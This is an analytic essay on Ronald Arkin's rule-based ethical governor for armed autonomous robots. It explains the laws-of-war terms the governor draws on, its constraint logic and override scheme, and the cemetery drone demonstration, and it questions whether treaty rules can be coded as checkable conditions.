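# Rule-based ethical governors for lethal robots and the judgment they presuppose

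## The proposal, the law it draws on and the objection

An ethical governor is a software component in an armed robot that permits or blocks each lethal action the robot proposes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea between 2006 and 2009 with US Army funding. His governor stores a list of constraints, which are rules whose conditions the software evaluates as true or false. Some come from the laws of war (international humanitarian law), which are the treaty and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict. Others come from the orders for a particular mission. If a proposed shot would break a prohibition, the robot does not fire. Arkin named the governor after James Watt's, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

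Arkin designed the governor for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and attribute it to the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, among others. The definition is wide enough to include landmines and missile interceptors, which have existed for decades. It also includes the sentry gun described in *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on such weapons. A commander switches the gun on, and it fires at whatever moves inside a given area. It still counts as autonomous even though the commander can switch it off. The definition excludes a drone whose remote pilot pulls the trigger. Arkin's proposal makes sense only for autonomous weapons with enough sensing and software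 to classify what is in front of them before they shoot.

### Five legal terms

Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Suppose a soldier searching a house finds a man aiming a rifle at her. She may shoot him but not his unarmed brother at the stove, and if the rifleman drops his weapon and raises his hands, she may no longer shoot him either. Arkin used nearly the same case in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), describing a room-clearing robot that must not fire on civilians or anyone who has surrendered.

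An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. This rule is called proportionality. A sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a combatant, but killing him with a bomb that brings down the block with forty residents inside would almost certainly be excessive, whereas shooting him from across the street would not be. The harm to the residents would be collateral damage, which is incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects from an attack on a military objective. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions states the rule but gives no number for "excessive". Under the Protocol, the comparison depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so the death toll does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

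Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians: checking the target, choosing the weapon and time that will harm the fewest people, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the facts change. A commander who wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a market should wait until the market closes, if the truck will still be there. Arkin tends to treat some of these steps as part of proportionality. He told Weng that proportionality includes finding a weapon that is sufficient for the target and does no more damage to the surroundings than necessary, which a lawyer would more likely call a precaution.

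The principle of military necessity permits an army to use the force it needs to defeat its enemy, unless another rule forbids it. Troops may blow up a bridge that carries enemy supplies, but they may not burn the farmhouse beside it out of spite, because that serves no military purpose. Arkin's system also uses the term more narrowly, for a value that a human assigns to show how important it is to destroy a particular target.

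Rules of engagement, unlike the law, are orders from a commander or a state that set when soldiers may or must use force on a given mission. They can be stricter than the law, and they change even when the law does not. *Training teams learn rules of engagement at Taji* (2006), a US military news story from DVIDS, quotes a soldier in Iraq who was taking a class on the current rules. He compared them with the rules on his first deployment in 2003, when "there were no warning shots." A robot loaded with the 2003 rules would have needed new ones by 2006.

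### How the project began

Arkin traces his interest to a 2004 symposium on robot ethics, where he heard about the Geneva Conventions as robots were starting to leave the laboratory. In 2006 he proposed a three-part project to the US Army Research Office. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it was a hard sell and that the $300,000, three-year grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Defense Department. The work began in July 2006. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the Army, gives the project two aims. The first was to find out what soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the public thought of lethal robots. The second was to put an ethical code, which the report calls an artificial "conscience", inside a robot's controller.

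A technical report followed in 2007. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier (2008) recommended the 117-page report to his readers and reprinted part of its summary, in which Arkin describes his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". By 2009 Arkin and his students had a working prototype in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator, where the governor checked the shots of a simulated fixed-wing drone. A book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, came out that May. The prototype was a proof of concept, and Arkin later told Weng that he had never intended it for the field. The Army's opinion of it is unclear. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," Arkin told *Communications of the ACM*.

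### The comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin says he is convinced that robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers can, though he denies that they will ever be perfectly ethical. If they do behave better than soldiers, fewer civilians will die, and for Arkin that is reason enough to pursue the research.

Much of Arkin's case rests on human traits that a robot can lack. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It also need not be prone to what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin says this probably played a part when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The rest of his case is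 that robots may have better sensors, use information from many sources faster, and be able to watch human teammates and report their violations.

Some of these advantages are much better supported than others. Robots already have no need to protect themselves, but this advantage does not depend on autonomy, because a drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger either. Arkin would probably answer that drone crews still kill civilians through error, and he cites press reports from 2010 that blamed crews for Afghan deaths. Holding fire helps only if the robot can use the extra seconds to work out who is in front of it, which brings back the problem of discrimination. Arkin expects machines to outdo humans at this in future, "despite the current state of the art". An unarmed camera could do much of the reporting of violations.

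Arkin's standard is open to dispute, and some of the evidence comes from his own project. In a survey he ran for the Army, 66 percent of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Soldiers and policymakers were more likely than the others to want the same standard for both. The typical respondent to the online survey was a young Western man who liked technology, so the figure does not measure public opinion. Still, a robot slightly better than the average soldier would meet Arkin's standard but could easily fall short of what most participants wanted.

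### What the Army survey measured

Arkin's main evidence on the conduct of real soldiers is an Army mental health survey from Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that a small Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006, and asked about battlefield ethics for the first time in this series of studies. The questionnaires were anonymous. Officials said they had picked the units with the most exposure to combat, according to HuffPost, so the sample does not represent American troops in Iraq as a whole.

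About 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines reported mistreating non-combatants. More than a third said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life. Arkin also lists these answers:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
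| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Published figures differ on how many soldiers would report a killing. Arkin's list implies up to 55 percent, while Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give 44 percent for the same 1,320 soldiers. On either figure, many would not report one. Warner and colleagues also found that 37 percent of soldiers had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13 percent had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed property, and 6 percent had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone.

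The survey does support part of Arkin's argument. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, and violations rose among troops who had lost a team member. If anger drives misconduct, a machine without anger has one fewer cause of misconduct. According to *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said when she presented the results that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated someone or damaged property.

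But a governor could not prevent most of the misconduct in the survey. Wood explains that the Army team counted theft, needless damage to property, and hitting or kicking as mistreatment, whereas a governor checks lethal actions. None of the answers Arkin lists shows how often soldiers fired on people they had no right to attack, and the item about killing covers only whether a soldier would report someone else. Arkin also cites an older study of Vietnam veterans that comes closer. All the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. These figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so they don't give a rate of unlawful killing either. Testing Arkin's hypothesis would require that rate for both soldiers and robots on the same sort of mission.

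Arkin told Weng that armies should use these robots only in high-intensity combat or war between states, not in modern counter-insurgency. The soldiers in his comparison were fighting a counter-insurgency in Iraq in 2006, a job he would not give to the robot.

Soldiers and robots also fail in different ways. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, points out in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) that soldiers who break the laws of war can nearly always understand what the law requires of them. Machines so far generally lack that ability. More than a quarter of the troops in the survey had met situations where they did not know what to do, which complicates the contrast a little, but being unsure in a hard case is different from not understanding what the law requires. A robot free of anger could still mistake a farmer with a shovel for a man with a rifle, and could repeat the mistake on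 every patrol.

Training may also raise the human standard. After the 2006 results, and similar ones in 2007, a US commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. In a session of 60 to 90 minutes, unit leaders showed and discussed clips from war films, including *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers of one brigade surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. Reports of needless property damage fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The study had no untrained control group, the two surveys covered different stages of the deployment, and the soldiers had recently heard from their own leaders which answers were right, so the true effect may well be smaller. Even so, if the training produced a fraction of that improvement,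 a robot that behaves better than the soldiers of 2006 would not necessarily behave better than soldiers with better training.

### The objection

Critics object that today's machines cannot apply the laws of war, and some add that no set of rules, however long, could capture a standard such as "excessive". A more modest objection is that the rules may work, but only while people supply the judgment behind them and update it as circumstances change.

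These claims are often made together, but they need different evidence. Arkin largely concedes the claim about present ability, listing among the "daunting problems" both translating international law into a form machines can use and the perception needed to tell combatants from non-combatants. On this point he disagrees with critics about the future, and better sensors and software could settle the disagreement in his favour.

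Better sensors would not answer the objection that rules cannot capture the standard. If the objection is right, even a robot that saw everything on the battlefield would have no formula for how many civilian deaths are too many. Schieman makes a milder form of the objection. A computer instruction names a definite condition and a definite action, whereas a rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless cases that nobody has written down. He places most laws somewhere in between. He does not think the difficulty is insurmountable, and regards it as an empirical question for artificial intelligence research.

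The claim about dependence on people is the hardest for Arkin to deny, because much of it describes his own design. He told Weng that capturing all the laws of war is impossible at present, that he encodes only those relevant to a narrow job such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and that a person decides how much each target matters. This dependence doesn't make the governor useless, since soldiers also work from orders that somebody else wrote. But a soldier who finds a family sheltering in a bunker that the briefing called empty can see that the briefing was wrong, whereas a governor can detect the error only if someone has given it a constraint and a sensor for that case.

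## How the governor permits or blocks a shot

The governor in Arkin's 2009 prototype sits between the robot's controller, which chooses its actions, and the hardware that carries them out. The controller combines a planner with fast reactions to sensor input. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", so an engineer could in principle add it to a robot without redesigning the controller. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), Arkin's group is generally credited with the first program that reasons explicitly about ethics.

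The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, a stage called evidential reasoning. In the second stage, constraint application, it uses those statements to test the proposed shot against stored rules. It then either lets the controller's command through or replaces it with one that does not fire.

### The formal aim

Arkin's team states the governor's purpose in set notation, with these symbols:

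| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_i$ | A situation the robot is in | A drone has found a group of enemy soldiers |
| $\rho$ | One response by the robot (the Greek letter rho) | Turn left |
| $P$ | The set of all possible responses | Everything the drone can do |
| $\rho_{lethal\text{-}ij}$ | Lethal response number $j$ in situation $i$ | Drop a particular bomb on the group |
| $P_{l\text{-}ethical}$ | The set of ethical lethal responses | Strikes that break no rule |
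| $P_{l\text{-}unethical}$ | The set of all unethical lethal responses | Any strike on a working hospital |
| $\varnothing$ | The null response | Hold fire |
| $C$ and $c_k$ | The set of stored constraints, and one constraint in it | The ban on attacking hospitals |

Every response $\rho$ that the robot carries out must meet this condition:

$$\rho \notin P_{l\text{-}unethical}$$

The robot must never make an unethical lethal response. When the controller proposes a lethal response, the governor must confirm that it belongs to $P_{l\text{-}ethical}$. If it does not, the governor replaces it with the null response. In their later account, Arkin and colleagues also let the governor substitute a different, ethically acceptable response.

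The null response, holding fire, always meets the condition because it is not a lethal act. A robot that never fired would therefore fully achieve the formal aim. The formula limits what the robot may do but gives it no reason to shoot, so that reason has to come from another part of the design.

The formula also refers to a complete list of unethical lethal responses, which no program contains. The governor can test the shot only against $C$, the constraints that people have written. Its verdict will match the formal aim only if those constraints cover every way the shot could be wrong and the information about the situation is correct, neither of which the logic can guarantee.

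### From sensor data to statements

A proposed shot goes first to a module called the evidence generator, along with the sensor data and the details of the target. The module also receives mission data, such as the boundaries of the kill zones (the areas where the orders allow the robot to fire), and intelligence from the Global Information Grid, the US military's data network. From these, it produces short statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone or that it is near a medical facility.

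The evidence generator posts its statements on the "evidence blackboard", a shared store that the next stage reads. The governor recomputes these statements each time the controller proposes a response. A truck that drives away from a hospital can therefore become a permitted target a few seconds later, without any change to the rules.

At this stage, the software converts uncertain readings into yes-or-no statements. Arkin's team assumed that the perception system would supply a pair $(p, \lambda)$ for each possible target, where $p$ is a class such as combatant or non-combatant and $\lambda$ is the certainty of that classification. Before the mission, someone sets a certainty threshold $\tau$ for each class. If $\tau$ is 0.90 for combatants, a man classified as a combatant with a certainty of 0.91 produces the same statement as one classified with a certainty of 0.99, and the constraint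 tests that follow treat them alike. The team intended to update these certainties with outside intelligence, but in 2009 it had not chosen a method and expected only that the method would be probabilistic.

Dennis and Fisher surveyed several programs for ethical reasoning and found that only the governors explicitly separated translating sensor data from reasoning about the result. This separation makes the design easy to reuse. They describe a later governor, by Shim and Arkin, that monitors conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles. Its evidence includes raised voices, and it intervenes with spoken remarks or gestures. Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with a different kind of rule but kept the basic architecture. Because that architecture fits both air strikes and home care, it contains very little about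 either, and all of the governor's information about war has to come from the statements and the constraints.

### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a record with several fields. The example that Arkin's team printed protects cultural property:

| Field | Entry in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Marks the rule as forbidding or requiring lethal action |
| Origin | Laws of war | Tells people where the rule comes from |
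| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition | Gives people a short label |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science | Explains the rule to the operator |
| Activity | Active | Switches the rule on or off for the mission |
| Classification | (absent from the example) | Groups rules, for instance under discrimination or proportionality, so that the software can apply them in order |
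| Logical form | `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` | States the condition that the software evaluates |

The verdict depends on the type, the activity flag and the logical form. The descriptions are for human readers, so the software would apply a mistake in the logical form even if the full description were correct.

Even in this example the two don't quite match. The description bans attacks on cultural property, whereas the logical form bans attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. This wider ban would stop the robot from shooting a rifleman in the street outside a museum, even if the robot's weapon could not damage the building. The extra caution may be sensible for a drone carrying bombs. But somebody has to decide how near is too near and which landmarks to list, and neither decision appears in the record.

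The 2009 prototype used propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". A small interpreter written in the programming language Lisp evaluated the combined statements. In the later account, Arkin and colleagues refer to first-order predicate logic, which can also express claims about every object of some kind. They considered deontic logic, a family of formal systems for reasoning about obligation and permission, but thought it better suited to healthcare and close human relationships. They argue that the laws of war and rules of engagement are already fairly clear about what they forbid and require. Arkin gave the same reason in his interview with Weng, published by Robohub, saying that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases."

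The logic of the cultural-property rule supports him, because joining two statements with "and" is simple. It is less clear that the rule itself is so explicit. The interpreter treats `TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` as a single item that is either true or false, so whether a ruined shrine counts as a landmark has to be settled before the interpreter runs.

### Two memories and two keys

The prototype keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds standing rules of engagement and prohibitions from the laws of war, which Arkin's team did not expect to change much. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can be prohibitions or obligations. In the demonstrations, for example, one mission rule forbids the drone from engaging enemy units outside the mission boundaries. The laws of war are stored only as prohibitions, so only rules of engagement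 can require a shot.

Changing long-term memory requires two-key permission, so no single person can do it. A commander in a hurry could not, for example, delete the ban on attacking hospitals an hour before take-off. Arkin's team specified this lock only for long-term memory, which makes sense because officers have to rewrite the mission rules for every flight. The lock protects against tampering by one person, but two keyholders who misunderstand a treaty in the same way can still approve a faulty constraint, which will then apply on every mission.

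Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, use the two-key idea for overrides in the field as well. The governor's verdict sets a variable called permission-to-fire, which enables the weapons when it is true. An operator's override reverses the variable:

| Governor's verdict | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
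| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One operator can stop a shot from the console. Forcing a shot that the governor has blocked takes coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, and the system then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forcing a shot, and suggest that it may be wise to leave the option out so that the system could err only by holding fire. Many participants in the project's opinion survey might have agreed, since 59 percent thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, according to Arkin's final report to the Army.

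The table describes an exclusive OR, and implementing it literally would be dangerous. Suppose the governor permits a shot and the operator overrides it because something looks wrong. A bus then drives into the area, and the governor's output changes to "do not fire". If the operator's override is still on, it now enables the weapon. Separate commands for stopping a shot and forcing one would solve the problem, and the different authorization rules for the two cases suggest that the designers intended something like this.

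### The decision algorithm

The main program is a loop that runs only while someone has authorized the robot to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. The governor relies on people for all three. Commanders and operators authorize the mission, a person assigns the military necessity level, and the operator accepts responsibility through a separate program, the responsibility advisor. The governor has no test for whether a commander should have authorized a mission, so it checks individual shots on a wrongly authorized mission just as it would on any other.

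While the preconditions hold, the program takes these steps in each cycle:

1. It checks whether the certainty of the target's classification reaches the threshold. If not, the robot does not fire. The algorithm contains no further instruction for this case except to report status and go round again, although Arkin and colleagues suggest that the robot could use tactics to make the classification more certain "instead of 'shooting first and asking questions later'".
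2. The constraint interpreter evaluates every active prohibition. All the conditions have to be false. A single true one blocks the shot, and no obligation can outweigh it.
3. If a prohibition has blocked the shot, the program checks whether a target it identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded. If so, it changes that person's status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise the robot holds fire, reports, replans and carries on with its mission.
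4. If no prohibition applies, the interpreter evaluates the active obligations. One true condition is enough. If there is none, the robot holds fire and carries on.
5. If an obligation applies, the program searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected civilian harm acceptable for a target of that importance. If the search succeeds, the robot engages the target.

The 2009 listing went straight from the search in step 5 to engaging the target, although the search routine could already return a failure that blocked the shot. The later version adds an explicit line for that failure.

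Steps 2 and 4 can be written as one condition. Call the set of active prohibitions $C_{forbid}$ and the set of active obligations $C_{obligate}$. A shot can go forward to the proportionality search only if

$$\text{every } c \in C_{forbid} \text{ is false, and at least one } c \in C_{obligate} \text{ is true.}$$

The interpreter sends its result to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the robot's hardware. If the result is a suppression message, the permitter changes the outgoing command to a nonlethal one. In the prototype, the robot then resumes its mission. The governor also reports to the planner which constraint blocked the shot, so that the planner or a human commander can try something else. Dennis and Fisher think it especially important that people can see how a machine reached an ethical decision, and they count the governors among the systems that can justify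 their reasoning explicitly. The justification covers only the constraint and the statements that triggered it, so an operator can learn that the target was near a cultural landmark but not why somebody put that landmark on the list.

### Missing orders and missing facts

Because at least one obligation must be true, the robot holds fire unless it has a positive order to shoot. In their paper on responsibility, Arkin and colleagues concede that it might be enough for a lethal action to be permissible, but they require it to be obligatory too, partly because this makes it easier to say who is responsible. Somebody wrote the order to fire on that kind of target, and the operator had to accept it before the mission. If the orders leave out a type of target, the robot will not attack it, even if an attack would be lawful.

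A soldier can often decide to spare a lawful target, perhaps because the man is running away and no longer seems worth killing. The robot fires once every test in the algorithm has passed, so only an operator who is watching and overrides in time can show that restraint.

Although the governor holds fire when it has no order, it may permit a shot because a fact is missing. If a clinic opened last week in a private house and no map or sensor has recorded it, the blackboard has no statement that the target is near a medical facility. If the interpreter treats missing statements as false, as logic programs commonly do, the hospital prohibition evaluates to false and the shot passes step 2.

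An engineer could reduce this danger by writing a prohibition that applies until there is evidence that the area is clear, such as a ban on firing wherever no one has checked for medical facilities in the past day. The architecture allows this, and it would make the governor considerably safer. But someone has to think of each check in advance, and each one makes the robot less useful, because a robot that must rule out every kind of protected site before firing may hardly ever fire.

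Arkin thinks the small number of tests is an advantage. According to *Ronald C. Arkin*, Park's synopsis of the 2009 book, he argues that battlefield ethics is easier to build into machines than other kinds of ethics. He starts from the conditions that the rules of engagement must oblige the robot to attack and that the attack must not conflict with any law of war. These conditions give a programmer a clearer structure than "be kind" would. But the second covers all the laws of war at once, so the program is simple partly because most of the difficulty is in the list of constraints.

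### Enemy soldiers in a cemetery

The team's best-known demonstration puts the governor in control of a simulated fixed-wing drone on a "hunter-killer" mission. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs along a set flight path. Its orders allow it to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones, one of which contains a cemetery. The designers set military necessity at 2 out of 5 because they assumed the area had no high-priority targets.

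The drone detects a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery, and the perception system classifies them with enough certainty to pass the threshold. The controller in these demonstrations defaults to firing on any enemy target it has identified, so it proposes a lethal response. The evidence generator then posts four relevant statements on the blackboard: the target is inside a kill zone, it has passed discrimination, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark.

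The interpreter retrieves the active constraints and checks the prohibitions. The condition for the ban on firing outside the mission boundaries is false, because the soldiers are inside a kill zone. The cultural-property prohibition has two parts, and the blackboard contains a statement for each, so its condition is true. One true prohibition is enough to block the shot, even though the mission orders require the drone to attack groups like this one. The program never reaches the obligations or the proportionality search. The interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, which stops the shot, and the drone flies on. The governor reports the constraint responsible to the human commander.

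Arkin and colleagues trace the scenario to an Associated Press story of September 14, 2006, "Military Declined to Bomb Group of Taliban at Funeral". They used the real event as "ground truth" when they demonstrated the responsibility advisor on the same case. Like the US military, the governor withheld fire. This is some evidence that its parts work together, because an error in the evidence generator, the interpreter or the permitter could have allowed the shot.

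The result is weak evidence of good judgment, because the designers knew the right answer and had encoded the reason for it. Their constraint mentions buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. A cemetery isn't a building, and it counted as a cultural landmark only because the designers treated it as one. Without that choice, the program would have found no violation of the cultural-property rule and moved on to the obligations. The funeral itself plays no part in the result. If the soldiers carried the coffin far enough down the road but stayed inside the kill zone, the prohibition would no longer apply. The drone's orders would then favour an attack, and the mourners' safety would depend on whether the perception system had counted them as civilians and how much civilian harm the proportionality search allowed.

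### The other parts of the architecture

The governor is one of four components in Arkin's design. Ethical behavioral control builds the constraints into the controller, so that it proposes only ethical actions. Before the mission, the responsibility advisor shows operators what the robot's orders require and records that they accept responsibility. The ethical adaptor reviews the results after the robot fires and can restrict its weapons for the rest of the mission.

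In his final report, Arkin lists prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the adaptor, but not of ethical behavioral control. The cemetery demonstration therefore used a controller with no ethical limits of its own. This made the governor's effect easy to see, because the drone would have attacked the funeral without it, but it also made the governor the only automatic safeguard before the shot. Arkin's team expected that a real system would probably constrain the controller too. A mistake in the governor would then matter less, unless both components relied on the same faulty constraint or the same wrong statement.

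### What the prototype showed

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab scenarios, including one with a convoy near a hospital. They stated that the figures for weapon effects and acceptable civilian harm were hypothetical, and that the constraints may not capture everything a battlefield requires. The scenarios show that the software can carry a command through every stage and block it for the intended reason. A few hand-built cases cannot show how often the governor would be wrong in cases nobody had prepared.

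Arkin and colleagues' largest assumption is that a robot can supply the governor's input by accurately discriminating between targets and measuring its own uncertainty despite the confusion of war. Arkin concedes that machines mostly cannot do this yet. Park likewise notes that the 2009 book starts from the hypothetical that all the other necessary technology exists.

Assuming that perception is already solved removes much of what would make the governor's task hard in practice. Dennis and Fisher point out that the governor's case studies supply the appropriate information as part of the scenario. In the cemetery demonstration, for example, the drone never had to work out from the air whether the men at the graveside were Taliban fighters or a dead man's relatives. The other systems Dennis and Fisher surveyed had much the same limitation. Their case studies either used very simple methods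 to turn sensor data into evidence or relied on an "oracle", which supplies facts to the program in the right form. Researchers normally assume a solution to one problem so they can work on another, and the governor's logic would still be useful if someone later built the perception system it needs.

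## Can the law of war be written as conditions a program can check?

Even if the governor had perfect information from its perception system about where every building stood, who was inside and what they were doing, someone would still have to turn the treaties, with their exceptions and loosely defined words, into conditions under which the robot may not fire.

### The coded rules and the treaty texts

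Arkin's team published three of the prototype's prohibitions, one from the mission's rules of engagement and two from the laws of war. They said the program used many more, and they printed the logical form of only the cultural-property rule. Comparing these examples with the treaties shows what a full translation would need, but an exception missing from the examples may exist elsewhere in the program.

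The description of the hospital rule is almost word for word the first sentence of Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime. Under that sentence, civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances be the object of attack". A programmer could code that easily. Under Article 19, however, a hospital can lose its protection, but only if people are using it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties and a "due warning" from the attacker has gone unheeded. The warning must include a reasonable time limit "in all appropriate cases".

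These conditions fit into a short formula, in which $\land$ means "and" and $\rightarrow$ means "if ... then":

$$H \land O \land W \land (A \rightarrow R) \land U$$

| Symbol | Statement | What a machine could measure | What someone must interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | People are using the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy | Gunfire from a window | Whether soldiers sleeping in the basement count |
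| $O$ | The acts fall outside the hospital's humanitarian duties | Radio traffic from the building | Whether a call for an ambulance that reveals troop positions is still medical work |
| $W$ | The attacker has given due warning | The time and wording of a broadcast | Whether the staff could hear, understand and believe it |
| $A$ | The case is one that calls for a time limit | Whether shots are still coming from the building | Whether troops under fire can afford to wait |
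| $R$ | The time limit is reasonable | Minutes since the warning | How long it takes to move patients on ventilators, and whether they have anywhere to go |
| $U$ | The warning has gone unheeded | Activity after the deadline | Whether a half-finished evacuation counts as heeding it |

A computer could evaluate the formula instantly once someone had decided the value of each of its six letters. Under Article 19, treating wounded soldiers is not a harmful act, and neither is storing the small arms taken from them until someone can hand them in. A programmer could code those two cases directly, but the article does not otherwise define "harmful". Even if a hospital loses its protection, its patients do not become lawful targets, so the attacker must still weigh the harm to them.

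Schieman makes a similar point about Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977, which requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The rule is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high and permits almost anything if it is low. He cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context, so the same rule may require different things in different communities.

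A design team could leave Article 19 out, so that the robot would never attack a hospital, even if a machine-gunner was firing from a ward at soldiers in the street. That would be stricter than the law and probably sensible for a drone with 500-pound bombs, although an enemy who discovered the rule could exploit it. Alternatively, an officer could apply Article 19 and switch off the protection for a particular building. The governor would then only be following the officer's interpretation of the treaty.

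The prototype's hospital rule was stricter than the treaty in another way. In one demonstration, the software blocked the bombing of an enemy convoy because the bomb would have damaged a nearby hospital. Article 18 forbids targeting a hospital, but lawyers generally treat damage to one from an attack on another target as a question of proportionality.

The cultural-property rule is further from its treaty. Article 53 of the 1977 Protocol forbids acts of hostility "directed against" monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of "the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples". The prototype's description is closer to Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which requires armies to spare historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. But Article 27 requires this only as far as possible, and only if nobody is using the building for military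 purposes at the time. The published description includes neither qualification. Article 53 also leaves in place the Hague Convention of 1954, under which a state can waive the protection where military necessity "imperatively requires" it.

Given coordinates and a radius, a program can easily check whether a target is within 200 metres of a mosque. But someone has to decide whether a village shrine belongs to the spiritual heritage of a people, and put it on a list or leave it off, because a program can't measure this. Armies already keep no-strike lists, and a governor that always checked them would be useful. The people compiling the list would also need to know whose law applied, since the United States, whose Army paid for Arkin's work, has signed the 1977 Protocol but not ratified it.

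A careful programmer would probably read both Article 18 and Article 19 because they are next to each other, but other rules depend on texts that are harder to find. Schieman calls this the global reasoning problem, meaning that to apply a law, people usually have to reconcile it with other laws, past cases and orders. His example is a ban in the 1907 Hague Regulations on killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interprets this as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". A programmer who had only the treaty sentence would be unlikely to reach that interpretation.

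He also describes a conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose. Soldiers may not attack medical vehicles marked with the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgencies, rules of engagement have often let them fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be used for life-saving care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A program could check for the emblem, but the rule is meant to help the wounded, and that purpose applies just as much to wounded people in unmarked vehicles.

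### The same funeral in a field

A variation on the cemetery demonstration can test the same problem. Suppose the enemy soldiers hold their funeral in an unmarked field inside the same kill zone. The coffin, mourners and prayers are the same, but no map lists the field as a cultural landmark.

As with the coffin carried down the road, the cultural-property prohibition would no longer apply, and the drone's orders would favour an attack. None of the published constraints would stop the attack, though an unpublished one could.

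Whether this is a mistake depends on why the drone should have spared the funeral in the cemetery. If the reason was the graves, the program has made no mistake, because the field had none before this funeral. If the reason was that some mourners might be civilians, the later check on civilian harm might still protect them, provided the robot could tell who was a civilian. But if the reason was that armies should not bomb people who are burying their dead, it applies equally in the field, and the published rules don't include it.

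The law does not clearly require that restraint. Soldiers at a funeral are still combatants, and the Geneva Conventions do not exempt them from attack. A drone that bombed the field might comply with the laws of war even though many commanders would refuse to order the attack. Others would attack, reasoning that the same men would be shooting at their troops the next day. So the moved funeral is a stronger objection to calling the governor "ethical" than to calling it lawful.

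Arkin's team could add another prohibition, `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetAttendingFuneral`. It would work until an enemy noticed and began holding planning meetings at staged funerals. The programmer could then add an exception for staged funerals, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a real funeral at which a commander was giving orders for an attack that night. The philosophical objection is that these revisions would never end. The need for revision doesn't by itself count against the governor, since human soldiers also get revised orders after surprises like these.

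### From Aristotle to autonomous weapons

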